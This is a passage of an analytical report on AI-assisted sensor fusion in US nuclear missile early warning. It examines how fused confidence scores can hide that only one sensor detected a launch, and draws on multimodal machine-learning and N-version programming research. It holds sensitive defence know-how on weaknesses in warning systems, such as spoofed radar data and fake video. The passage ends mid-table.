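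Cutting false tracks by 80 percent would leave 240 for each real launch instead of 1,200. This would greatly reduce the work, but passing the filter would still be weak evidence that a particular track is real. If the filter keeps every real launch and a fifth of the false tracks, passing it multiplies the odds that a track is real by five, whereas the independent radar report in the earlier example multiplied them by 1,000. The filter also re-examines data from the satellites that made the first report, so its output cannot independently confirm that report.

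An officer would also need to know how many real launches the filter rejects. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET that the design should prevent the filter from rejecting any real missile, but this is a goal, not a measured error rate. Such rejections would matter most in an attack with a missile that flies differently from those in the training data.

In March 2026 Space Systems Command described a broader plan that divides AI into general tools, tools for particular professions and tools for particular missions (Edwards, 2026, *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*). The last group includes systems that help missile warning operators identify tracked threats. Edwards lists these systems separately from tools that analyse launches for space surveillance, but she does not name them or say whether crews use them every day or whether they serve strategic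 or theatre warning. Northrop's filter may be one of them.

### The FORGE ground system

FORGE, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution, is the new ground system for the infrared satellites. Its software turns satellite data into missile tracks, and the Space Force first used the software for theatre warning. According to Breaking Defense's *Next-Gen OPIR* (2024), the first delivery went to a centre at Buckley that supports theatre warning. The 11th Space Warning Squadron, also at Buckley, accepted the second delivery for operations on 23 September 2025. Space Operations Command described the new software as faster, more accurate and more automated, but did not mention machine learning.

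Programme leaders have given two dates for FORGE's role in strategic warning. In 2024 Lt. Col. Morgan Sparks, who then led the programme, told Breaking Defense that later deliveries would extend FORGE to ITW/AA in 2026. A year later Lt. Col. Dan Groller, then in the same post, said FORGE would fully replace the SBIRS ground system for strategic warning once its command-and-control software was ready. He expected this in 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025). Both plans could hold if FORGE processes strategic data first and takes over control of the satellites later. Neither the officers' accounts nor the September 2025 announcement shows that FORGE already feeds ITW/AA.

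Lockheed Martin is to supply interim software for the first Next-Gen OPIR satellite until the full system is ready. Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) reported that the satellite's launch had slipped from late 2025 to March 2026 at the earliest. The satellite was still awaiting launch in October. Several companies share the software work. SciTec received $259 million in April 2025 to develop the data processing, according to Space Systems Command. The command separately awarded BAE Systems $151 million for a prototype of the command-and-control software.

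FORGE matters to confirmation even if it never uses machine learning. The Space Force intends it to process data from SBIRS, Next-Gen OPIR and the planned satellites in medium and low orbits. Crews could then compare data from these satellites more easily, but one software fault could corrupt the results from all of them at once. The published descriptions cover only infrared satellites, so such a fault should not affect radar data processed elsewhere. But Groller also called FORGE the future baseline "for all of missile warning and tracking", so anyone assessing the finished system should check whether it also processes radar data.

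### The request for confidence-scored alerts

The clearest public proposal to fuse radar and satellite data comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology. In September 2026 it asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". Military Times reported that the software should produce "actionable, confidence-scored alerts" by combining live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports.

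The alerts may support workflows in which an analyst must act before anything else happens, workflows in which a person supervises and can intervene, and automated workflows. The unit also wants direct links to other machines that would drive automated command and control. Results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two.

Agahi cites the request in a discussion of nuclear early warning. Military Times does not mention ITW/AA or nuclear warning, and "space and missile threats" could mean attacks on satellites or short-range missiles. The request is good evidence that the Pentagon wants fused scores for some kind of missile threat, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon plans to automate strategic warning.

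If such software did serve strategic warning, it might issue an alert within seconds of receiving satellite data. On Marsh's timeline, radar detection comes at least three and a half minutes after satellite detection, so the alert could use only infrared data and whatever intelligence the software had. It might still carry a high score, and an officer who knew that the software accepts radar data could easily assume that radar had contributed to the score.

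The unit expects 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes, so a single burst could hold nearly three hours of ordinary data at the higher rate (5,000 ÷ 30 ≈ 167 minutes). Bursts seem most likely in a large raid or a widespread disturbance, when officers would most need the alerts. Military Times does not report whether the five-second limit applies during bursts. Companies must also demonstrate better speed and accuracy than existing systems in detecting, characterising and attributing events. The article does not mention any test of whether errors in one input affect how the software treats another.

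### Missile defence and space surveillance

Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, will need software to assign interceptors to targets. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that the shield's command-and-control system is taking shape and that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in it. The Missile Defense Agency has also experimented with algorithms that distinguish missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings, according to Hays.

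Speed matters more in missile defence than in strategic warning, because a false warning of nuclear attack could lead to a far worse mistake than firing an expensive interceptor at a false track. The upgraded warning radars serve both missions, so a commander may receive a missile defence track and a warning report from the same radar. The two would not be independent confirmations. Sharing a radar also does not make Golden Dome software part of ITW/AA.

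A team at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, built AI tools for space surveillance that help analysts track objects in orbit and warn of possible collisions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *As Space Gets More Crowded, Space Force Needs New AI Tools*. These tools could help missile warning indirectly, since a better catalogue of orbiting objects makes it easier to recognise a falling rocket body like the one that set off the Mount Hebo alarm. But good performance at identifying orbiting objects is not evidence that a program can identify a missile.

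### The military case

General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to Hays. Edwards reports that Bartley Stewart, data and AI officer at Space Systems Command, named three benefits: faster responses, less mental effort for operators and more confidence in the data. Stewart added that his command puts the accuracy of decisions ahead of adopting AI.

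The argument from workload is the strongest. As Stengel pointed out, more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and the Space Force is buying more sensors. The workload may grow later than planned, though. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Can DOD’s Ambitious New Missile-Threat Tracking System Deliver?* (2026) that the new low-orbit constellation was behind schedule and over its first cost estimates. Its six recommendations included checking whether new critical technologies were ready. The Pentagon agreed with five and partly agreed with the other. By November 2026, Kratos, a contractor on the Resilient Missile Warning and Tracking programme, had got only as far as completing its review of system requirements, according to *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme* (Singsit, 2026).

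The argument that machine learning saves time is weaker for confirmation. Most of the wait for radar is because the Earth's curve hides the missile, and faster software cannot change that. In Marsh's slowest submarine case, the radar report would come too late for a launch order even if software assessed it instantly. Faster processing could help more in the first minutes, when crews decide whether to call a conference about a satellite track.

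Automation is not always faster. DVIDS's *Spc. 3 Aliyah Sharks strengthens missile warning and tracking mission*, an official military profile, credits a mobile warning operator with outperforming a key automated task every time, which improved the speed and accuracy of missile reports. One admiring profile that does not identify the task is weak evidence about the system, but it suggests that buyers should compare new software with trained crews as well as with older software.

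Hays argues more convincingly that if AI made warning data clearer, leaders could hold longer conferences with more people. That benefit depends on a rule requiring officers to spend the time saved on checking the warning. Without one, leaders who are alerted earlier may just decide sooner.

### The critics' case and the replies

Hays supports some uses of AI in warning but fears that automation could speed up the process and bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first indication. This is the critics' objection most relevant to dual phenomenology. Supporters can reply that fusion software combines data from more sensors than an officer could follow unaided. Both may be right, since software can take data from every sensor and still issue an alert before radar data are available to contradict the satellite's.

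He also ranks possible uses by risk. Routine monitoring of sensors is low risk, automated triage of information in command centres is medium, and automated threat assessment by opaque or unverified models is high. A false-track filter could move from low to medium risk if it hid rejected tracks instead of marking them. A fused score could become high risk without any software change if officers began to treat it as the assessment.

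Critics also doubt that software can judge intent. Agahi argues that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to decide whether a launch is a threat. The Kuril Islands and Norwegian launches support her argument, because both involved real missiles or rockets whose purpose was in doubt. The Defense Innovation Unit's plan to add intelligence reports could supply some of that context, but a mistaken belief about an enemy's intentions could then raise the score of an ambiguous track.

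False intelligence could have the same effect. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Erin Dumbacher warned that an AI-supported intelligence platform might raise a false alarm about an enemy's mobilisation, and that a convincing fake video could persuade a leader that an attack was imminent. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*, a Bulgarian account of the essay, reports that she wants people to keep control of early warning systems. A fake video cannot create a radar echo, so an officer who saw the radar report separately could check the video against it. That check is harder once software has merged live video with sensor data.

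The replies to these concerns mostly propose safeguards. Hays recommends explanations that commanders can follow, independent audits, and tests in which experts try to deceive the system. Agahi sees a defensive use for AI in spotting unusual sensor readings that indicate a faulty instrument. Such a tool would not have caught the June 1980 fault, which was not in the sensors.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* raises a different objection, about software that tries to predict launches. Its example is Rhombus Power, which reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate. Company officials reply that their software has also calmed a crisis, by showing that activity at Pakistani bases that might have looked like nuclear escalation was not. Retired Lt. Gen. John Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center,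 considers widespread AI monitoring of other states' nuclear forces especially destabilising.

Dual phenomenology offers no protection at that stage, because a missile that has not left the ground has no plume for a satellite to detect and no trajectory for a radar to track. An accuracy of 78 percent also means little for rare events. If a system were right 78 percent of the time whether or not an attack was coming, its alert would multiply the odds of attack by about 3.5 (0.78 ÷ 0.22). Odds of one in a million would rise to only about 3.5 in a million. The company's predictions covered many kinds of event, so its accuracy for nuclear launches could be higher or lower.

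Critics may overstate how close any of this is to nuclear use. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), said that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They said work continued on cybersecurity for nuclear command. Hays likewise found no explicit US decision to put AI at the critical decision points of nuclear command. However, former officials on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discussed where AI was starting to enter early warning.

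### What the rules on AI cover

Four public statements set out US policy on AI or human control in nuclear command. The table gives their content, based on reports by Hays, Dnes.bg and War on the Rocks.

| Statement | What it covers | What it requires of people | Independent sensors in the reported wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Strategy, 2022 | Decisions to use nuclear weapons or stop using them | A person stays in the loop | Not mentioned |
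| US–China statements, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Humans keep control | Not mentioned |
| Defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | Nuclear safeguards | Positive human action to execute a presidential decision | Not mentioned |
| Strategic Command's statement to the Senate, March 2025 | Informing and executing presidential decisions | A person stays in the loop | Not mentioned |

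Section 1638 is the only one of the four in a statute. In it, Congress states as policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", whether through the functioning of weapons, through "the validation of communication from command authorities", or through a loss of human action in carrying out an order. Communication from command authorities means orders going down to the forces, so the phrase does not cover sensor reports, which go up. A lawyer might argue that dual phenomenology is itself a nuclear safeguard, but nothing in the three examples suggests this. Congress may add to the policy in a later annual defence authorization act.

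Cotton's statement covers more of the warning process than the others do. He promised to keep a person involved in every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Assessing a missile warning surely informs such a decision, so on a natural reading a person must take part in the assessment. Reading a fused score and passing it on could count as taking part.

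The US–China statements deal only with the final decision, so each country remains free to automate its early warning. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a valuable first step, and the former officials on ChinaTalk regard it as a starting point. Hays says that no binding agreement or even shared norm governs AI in nuclear decisions. He seems to overstate the lack of a shared norm, since the two governments have publicly accepted the same principle, but he is right that it does not bind them.

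Suppose a satellite mistakes a reflection for a launch, and fusion software trained to expect a matching radar track classifies a faint radar echo as a missile. The display shows one alert with a score of 98 percent. An officer reads it, the NORAD commander reports an attack, and the president gives an order, which crews carry out by hand. People have acted at every step that these four statements cover, but none of them has received independent radar evidence.

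A requirement for independent evidence has to come from the rules on warning itself. SI 534-16 and the 2022 directive together imply that a second source is needed, but their published passages do not explain how to count a fused result. Hays comes closest to an explicit standard when he writes that fusion algorithms must work while "preserving corroborated indications from independent sensors", but he is an outside scholar whose recommendation does not bind developers. A company could therefore claim that one score based on radar and satellite inputs satisfies the older rules, while an officer could insist on two separate reports, and the public wording does not settle who is right.

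## How fusion keeps or removes independence

A fused score can replace separate infrared and radar reports only if the software formed both reports before combining them and neither influenced the other. Whether the software meets this condition depends mainly on the stage at which it combines the two kinds of data. Engineers use three basic designs, which combine separate decisions, merge separate tracks, or feed both kinds of data into one network.

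### Where the two reports stop being separate

Combining separate decisions comes closest to traditional confirmation. One program analyses the satellite's infrared data and decides whether they show a launch and where the missile is heading. Another does the same with the radar echoes. A final rule combines the two decisions, for example by requiring both programs to report an attack or by multiplying their likelihood ratios. The two reports stay separate until the rule combines them, and the system can store both for an officer to read afterwards.

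The label "decision-level fusion" does not guarantee that each sensor makes a separate decision about whether an object is a missile. *Sensor fusion for boost phase interception of ballistic missiles* (Humali, 2006) used the term for a design that combined positions. Radars supplied the missile's distance and two angles, and satellites supplied only the angles. Four algorithms, one of them an averaging technique, combined these results to locate the missile for an interceptor while the missile's motor was still burning. That task does not require such a decision from either sensor.

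In a merged-track design, each sensor's program first turns a series of detections into a track, which is an estimate of the object's position and velocity with a measure of uncertainty. Matching software then works out which infrared and radar tracks belong to the same object. A merging step combines the matched tracks, and a classifier assesses whether the result is a threat. The two tracks that enter the merging step are the last data kept separate by sensor. They show where each sensor placed the object, but not whether either sensor's data alone would have justified a warning. If the system keeps only the merged track, an officer can't check how far apart the original two were.

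Some systems select one track instead of merging several. *Track score processing of multiple dissimilar sensors* (Patsikas, 2007) considered a launch observed by seven ground radars, two infrared satellites and two lidars, which measure distance with laser light. A scoring function rated each sensor's track, and the best track could then guide an interceptor. This makes sense for an interceptor, which needs one accurate track, but it would be misleading on a warning display, because the track shown would come from only one of the eleven sensors feeding the system.

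A joint network combines the data earliest. In the simplest version, satellite and radar measurements enter the same first layer, so there are never separate reports. In another common version, each sensor's data first pass through an encoder, a part of the network that converts them into a list of numbers called features. Shared layers then mix the two lists, and a final layer produces the score. Each list comes from one sensor alone, but it is not a report, because none of its numbers is a decision about whether that sensor detected a missile.

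Early mixing lets the network use detailed relationships between the sensors' data that a final rule would miss. According to *Context-specific Credibility-aware Multimodal Fusion with Conditional Probabilistic Circuits* (2026), it also makes the network very sensitive to noise and each source's contribution hard to trace. The software company Stottler Henke has combined infrared and radar features for missile defence, to classify objects and judge which are lethal. In an undated account, *Data Fusion for Space Object Classification using Human-Quality Artificial Intelligence*, the company claims better results than other systems with the same data. It has a commercial interest in that claim, and classifying objects is a different task from warning of an attack.

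Hybrid designs add decision branches, so the network can output an infrared decision and a radar decision alongside the fused score. These branches are separate only if they split off before the data first mix. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical–SAR Object Detection* (2026), which concerns optical and radar images, points out that earlier methods for controlling an unreliable sensor did not compare a control placed before the first mixing step with one placed after it. For confirmation, a control placed after that step comes too late, because switching off the radar features there still leaves "infrared" features that radar data have already changed.

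### A score of 99 percent without confirmation

Even a design with two separate decisions can produce a high score that one sensor alone supports. Suppose the odds of an attack are one to a million. An infrared model mistakes a reflection for a missile and multiplies the odds by a billion, although its real record would justify a factor of only 1,000. The radar covers the area and detects nothing. It would detect 90 percent of real attacks, so its silence divides the odds by ten:

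1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 × 1/10 = 100

The fused odds are 100 to 1, which the system displays as a score of 99 percent. Before the radar searched, the score was 99.9 percent, so finding no missile on radar lowered it by less than one point. With the justified infrared factor of 1,000, the fused odds would have been 1 to 10,000. A rule requiring both sensors to agree would have withheld confirmation.

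Two genuine detections could give the same score. If each sensor multiplied the odds by 10,000, the result would again be 100 to 1. An officer who receives only "99 percent" therefore can't tell a confirmed warning from one that the radar contradicts.

Correcting the infrared factor, the number by which the infrared reading multiplies the odds of an attack, is more practical than improving the radar. A better radar would not solve the problem. The infrared model alone put the odds at 1,000 to 1, so the radar's silence would have to divide them by 1,000 to make them even, which means the radar would have to detect 99.9 percent of attacks. A network trained on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events implies an infrared factor of a billion when it outputs a 99.9999999 percent probability of attack, and it can do so even for an event unlike any in its training data. Justifying that factor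 by counting would take about a billion harmless events. At the 6,500 potential missile events a month that Space Systems Command reports, collecting them would take nearly 13,000 years.

Dempster–Shafer fusion, another way of combining evidence, can also hide the contradiction. Each source's output splits belief between the possible answers and "don't know". *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (2026) gives the rule for two sources: multiply their beliefs, discard the part on which they conflict, and rescale what remains. Suppose the infrared model assigns 99.9 percent to an attack and 0.1 percent to "don't know", while the radar assigns 90 percent to no attack and 10 percent to "don't know". The conflicting part is 0.999 × 0.9, or about 90 percent of the total. Of the remaining 0.1009, the part assigned to an attack is 0.999 × 0.1, or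 0.0999, which rescales to 99 percent.

The paper recommends this rule on the ground that it penalises conflicting evidence instead of averaging it out. In this example it does the reverse, because rescaling removes the conflict from the answer. The calculation still produces the 90 percent conflict figure, and the paper's method summarises such figures across sources. A warning system could display that figure next to the score, but most systems apparently don't. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reviewed earlier work and found that models use conflict internally, to change the weights, decline to answer or send the case elsewhere, but do not show it to the person who receives the result.

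Training can make it harder for contrary evidence to lower the score. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that errors in fused systems often coincide with a loss of confidence after fusion. Its training method penalises fused confidence that is lower than a single-sensor branch's. This may train an overconfident infrared branch to lower its own score, which would help in the 99 percent case. But it may also make the fused score less likely to fall below the infrared score when a working radar finds nothing, even though it should fall in that case. The ordinary training objective counteracts this effect by penalising confident mistakes, but only if the training data include such cases.

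Some developers remove training examples in which the sources conflict, according to *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (2024). A network trained on the remaining examples would have no example of radar contradicting the satellites. The paper's method keeps the conflicting examples, gives less weight to a source that seems unreliable and reports more uncertainty. This is safer than giving a confident answer, but the software must still determine which sensor is unreliable, and in a real alarm the people on the warning conference may be trying to answer the same question.

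### Counting the same evidence twice

In the 99 percent example, the radar's evidence was independent but too weak to matter. When tracks are merged, the radar can also appear to add evidence that the system already had. Suppose the radar's software takes its starting position and speed from a satellite track. The resulting radar track contains some satellite data. If the merging step then treats the two tracks as independent, it counts those data twice and underestimates the uncertainty.

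*Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists four causes of such hidden correlation between tracks: shared starting assumptions, overlapping observations, common motion models, and information relayed between robots. Missile warning could have all four. Both trackers might be set up to expect a launch from a known missile field, or use the same model of how a particular missile flies. Two infrared tracks might use observations from the same satellite, and a site's data might reach the merging software by two routes.

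Engineers have a classical remedy for tracks whose correlation they don't know, called covariance intersection. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the two estimates of position, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ their covariance matrices, which describe the size and direction of the likely errors. The method calculates a merged estimate *x* with covariance *P*:

*P*⁻¹ = ω*P*₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω)*P*₂⁻¹

*x* = *P*(ω*P*₁⁻¹*x*₁ + (1 − ω)*P*₂⁻¹*x*₂)

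The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says designers can choose it to minimise a measure of total uncertainty, such as the trace of *P* (the sum of its diagonal entries). Ordinary fusion of independent tracks uses the same formulas without the weights, so it adds all the information in both tracks. In covariance intersection the weights sum to one, so the fused track gets only a weighted average of that information.

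*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) compares ordinary fusion with covariance intersection in one dimension, using two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion gives a variance of 0.5. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1, which is correct if the two estimates are copies of the same data. For two predicted impact points with errors of 50 km each, ordinary fusion would give an error of 35 km and covariance intersection 50 km.

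Covariance intersection still helps when the sensors have different strengths. Suppose an infrared track is accurate to 10 km from east to west and 30 km from north to south, and a radar track has these figures reversed. Ordinary fusion gives an accuracy of 9.5 km in both directions. Covariance intersection with equal weights gives 13.4 km, which is worse than the better sensor's 10 km in each direction but much better than the other's 30 km.

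This caution makes the estimates less precise. *State Estimation* (2026) notes that they are pessimistic because the method treats all the data as totally correlated and can't use any independent information they contain. The lost precision is acceptable for a warning, where claiming too much precision could make two reports of the same missile seem to contradict each other, or lead officers to rule out impact areas that are still possible. But the method protects only against unknown correlation, so it can't correct a track whose stated error was too small to begin with.

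In one dimension, covariance intersection keeps only the track with the smaller stated error, so an understated error can determine the result. If the stated error is 10 km for the infrared track and 20 km for the radar track, the uncertainty is smallest when ω equals 1, and the "merged" track is the infrared track alone. Covariance intersection also does not test whether an attack is under way. It will correctly merge two precise tracks of a falling rocket stage without identifying the object.

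Designers can take a similar precaution with likelihood ratios by raising each ratio to the power of its weight before multiplying. With weights of one half, two reports that would each multiply the odds by 1,000 on their own multiply them by 1,000 together, instead of by a million. This is right if the radar report merely repeats the infrared one, but far too cautious if it is independent.

### When training favours one sensor

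A joint network may learn to rely on one sensor even though it receives data from both. Experiments on this have used hand gestures, product listings, hospital records and handwritten digits. None tested missile warning, so they can't provide error rates for it. But a warning network might share the faults they reveal, because those faults arise from the way such networks train.

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (2022), Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues trained networks to recognise 25 hand gestures from colour video and depth images. Each network had a colour branch and a depth branch that passed information to each other. To measure how much one branch gained from the other, the team replaced the incoming information with its average over the training data and calculated what share of its accuracy the receiving branch lost. In one network, the colour branch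 lost 63 percent of its accuracy, while the depth branch lost only 1 percent.

So the output labelled "colour" depended mainly on depth. On a warning display with one line for infrared and another for radar, both lines could likewise depend mostly on the satellites. Comparing them would then give an officer false reassurance.

Ordinary accuracy tests might not reveal the problem. On the gesture data, fused networks trained from scratch were 79.8 percent accurate, compared with 77.6 percent for the best single-sensor network. Judged by accuracy alone, fusion was working, so a buyer would have had no reason to test further.

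Wu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to what they call greedy learning. A network relies on the input it learns from fastest. Once it can avoid most training errors using that input, it has few errors left from which to learn to use the other. They demonstrated the danger with an artificial set of digit images, in which each example paired a grey image with a coloured one. The colour was a strong clue to the digit during training but not in the test. A network that used only the grey images scored 99 percent, while the fused network scored 45 percent.

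Simulated attacks could contain a shortcut of this kind. If a simulator gave every missile an unusually clean plume, a network could classify nearly all the training cases from the plume alone and learn little from the radar. The fault would appear only when a real plume was faint or a reflection looked like a clean plume.

Separate encoders don't necessarily prevent this. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) studied a network that gave each input its own encoder and combined the encoders' features only near the end, by adding them. They proved that, for a simplified kind of data, training the whole network at once makes the encoders compete, and only some of them learn useful features. Which ones do depends partly on the network's random initial weights. In their experiment with product images and text, the image encoder's accuracy fell to zero for some categories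 it could recognise when trained alone.

"Late fusion" in a machine-learning paper may therefore mean that the network combines the data late in the calculation, even though both encoders were trained together. For confirmation, separation during training matters as much as separation during use. Huang and colleagues' proof applies to joint training, so it gives no reason to expect the same competition between an infrared program and a radar program that developers train separately and connect only through a final rule.

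In *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse*, Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue that the cause lies in the shared layers, where a single artificial neuron often handles features from more than one input. If useful features from one input share a neuron with noise from another, the network can't use those features without also letting in the noise, and the noisy input's useful features lose their effect. They tested the theory on hospital records and on paired images and sounds.

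Their remedy may improve accuracy but weaken confirmation. It trains the underused encoder to produce features close to those of the encoder the network still relies on. A related method adjusts all the encoders until another network can't easily identify which input the features came from. In missile warning, either method would make the radar encoder's features resemble the infrared encoder's. The fused score might improve, but agreement between the two encoders would become weaker evidence of an attack. Wu and colleagues' method carries less of this risk. It detects which input the network is underusing and adds training steps that make the network learn from that input. This raised accuracy on the digit images from 45 to 91 percent.

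### When one sensor steers or replaces the other

While a system is running, a satellite report can influence the radar by lowering its threshold. The same effect may be hard to notice in a joint network because no one sets a threshold. The connections in Wu and colleagues' networks rescaled each branch's features using information from both, so a strong infrared signal in such a network could amplify a faint radar feature.

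How a fusion system handles missing data can also affect independence. Radar normally detects a missile minutes after the satellites do, so the designers of a system that starts with the satellite report have to decide what it does until radar data arrive.

Studies of self-driving cars show how much fused systems can differ in how heavily they depend on each sensor. They usually report mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and classifying objects. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) tested a well-known system that combines cameras with lidar. With clear data from both, it scored 68.5. Heavily obstructing the cameras lowered the score only to 65.7, but heavily obstructing the lidar lowered it to 50.1. *MambaFusion* (2026) removed each sensor completely. Its system kept 85 percent of its precision without cameras and 67 percent without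 lidar. The developers had randomly withheld sensor data during training.

Fusion that still works when a sensor fails is useful in a car, which must keep avoiding obstacles when mud covers a camera. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) adds a module to reduce the loss of performance when data is missing or corrupted. A missile warning system also needs to keep working if it loses a radar. But the better it works with one sensor, the less its output reveals about whether there were two. However robust the system is, someone reading the output needs to know which sensors supplied data for that event.

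Filling in missing data makes the difficulty worse. *ModalPatch* (2026) describes a module that predicts a missing sensor's features from earlier moments. When the researchers dropped 30 percent of the data, the module raised precision by an average of 11 points. In one demonstration, cameras and lidar both dropped out and the system still detected objects. This is reasonable for a fraction of a second on a road, because the car ahead is very likely still there. A missile warning system that worked this way could keep showing a track that no sensor was observing.

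Software could also estimate missing radar features from the infrared ones. Chaudhuri and colleagues propose using their method to find substitutes for missing inputs. Such an estimate would tend to match the infrared report even when that report was false, so it should never count as confirmation. Leaving the radar features blank is more informative, provided the system records whether the radar has not yet had the missile in view or has searched the right place and found nothing. The first case leaves the warning unconfirmed, while the second is evidence against it. A network that fills in typical values in both cases loses this distinction.

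An adversary can also deceive fused sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that false or missing radar data affected some fusion algorithms more than others.

### When separately built programs make the same mistakes

Developers could avoid joint training by having one team build the infrared program and another build the radar program. Software engineers have long asked whether programs built separately also fail independently, and the best-known test of this used a missile defence problem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson examined a proposal to have several teams write versions of the same program and decide between their outputs by vote. The case for voting rested on the assumption that the versions would fail independently.

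Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to examine simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and 23 were correct in more than 99.9 percent of cases.

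But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. The reported statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases, a tenth as many. In two of the cases, eight programs failed. Using programs from two universities did not help, since the common faults the pair first analysed all involved programs from both. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders.

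Knight and Leveson warned against reading too much into one small program. They concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described the experiment inaccurately.

Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They combined 23 models from several companies with three programming languages and obtained 48 programs that passed the entry test. The programs again failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest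 circle that contains them. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different coding systems whose failures the team could compare, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

Voting among three of these programs still reduced the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131, mostly by outvoting a few bad programs. It removed errors that only one program made but kept errors that the programs shared. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group of three failed only 419 times, but the cutoff for the worst 5% of single programs was also close to that, at 429 failures.

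Studies of language models give similar results. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and measured how much voting improved the output (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*). Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to multiple-choice questions (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*).

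| Study | Separately produced items | Expected if errors were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 programs by students | About 126 shared failures per million cases | 1,255 |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 programs by AI coding systems | 115 shared failures per million cases | 429 |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Groups of five programs by language models | The full gain from voting | 44% of that gain |
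| Kim and colleagues | Answers from 71 language models | Same wrong answer in 33% of shared errors | 60% |

Better models may not reduce the problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. Even a large majority gives weak protection against shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 of the models was 84.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, including one on which all 37 gave the same wrong answer.

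These figures probably overstate the danger for a well-designed warning system. In every study, the programs or models received the same input, so a difficult case was difficult for all of them. An infrared program and a radar program receive measurements of different physical effects, so a reflection that causes an error in the infrared program does not appear in the radar data. Sending the same satellite data to several AI models is much closer to the experiments, and a unanimous vote among those models would not count as confirmation.

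The independence of infrared and radar programs depends on what their developers share. There are no real attacks to learn from, so both teams might train their programs on simulations from one source. If the simulator got a missile's flight path wrong, both programs could miss the same real missile. Both teams might also follow the same specification of what counts as a threat, as the students did.

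Shared labels link the two sensors more directly. Suppose developers label archived radar data "missile" wherever the satellites reported a launch. Where that report was false, the radar program learns to classify whatever the radar recorded, perhaps a piece of debris, as a missile. Testing the program against the same labels would hide the fault. Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one language model to mark another's answers. The marking model overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

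It is hard to show that two programs fail independently at the level of reliability nuclear warning needs. In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish independence for software that must almost never fail, and that arguments from judgment are too weak to justify assuming it. Tests can reveal a link between two programs, as they did for the students' programs, but a test that found no shared failures would show only that any link was too weak to appear in that number of cases. The common-cause calculation suggests that the risk would double if just one false alarm in 20,000 had a shared cause.

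## What a conference can check when it is shown a fused result

Testing cannot rule out every shared fault, so the officers on a warning conference may be the last people able to notice that a confident score came from one sensor. Suppose an infrared satellite has reported a launch, no radar has detected a missile, and two separate conferences meet about the event. One receives the infrared report and the status of each radar. The other receives only a fused score of 99 percent, which an overconfident reading of the infrared data can produce without support from radar.

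| Question | Infrared report and silent radar | Fused score only |
|---|---|---|
| Which sensors detected the event? | The satellite did and the radar did not | Unknown |
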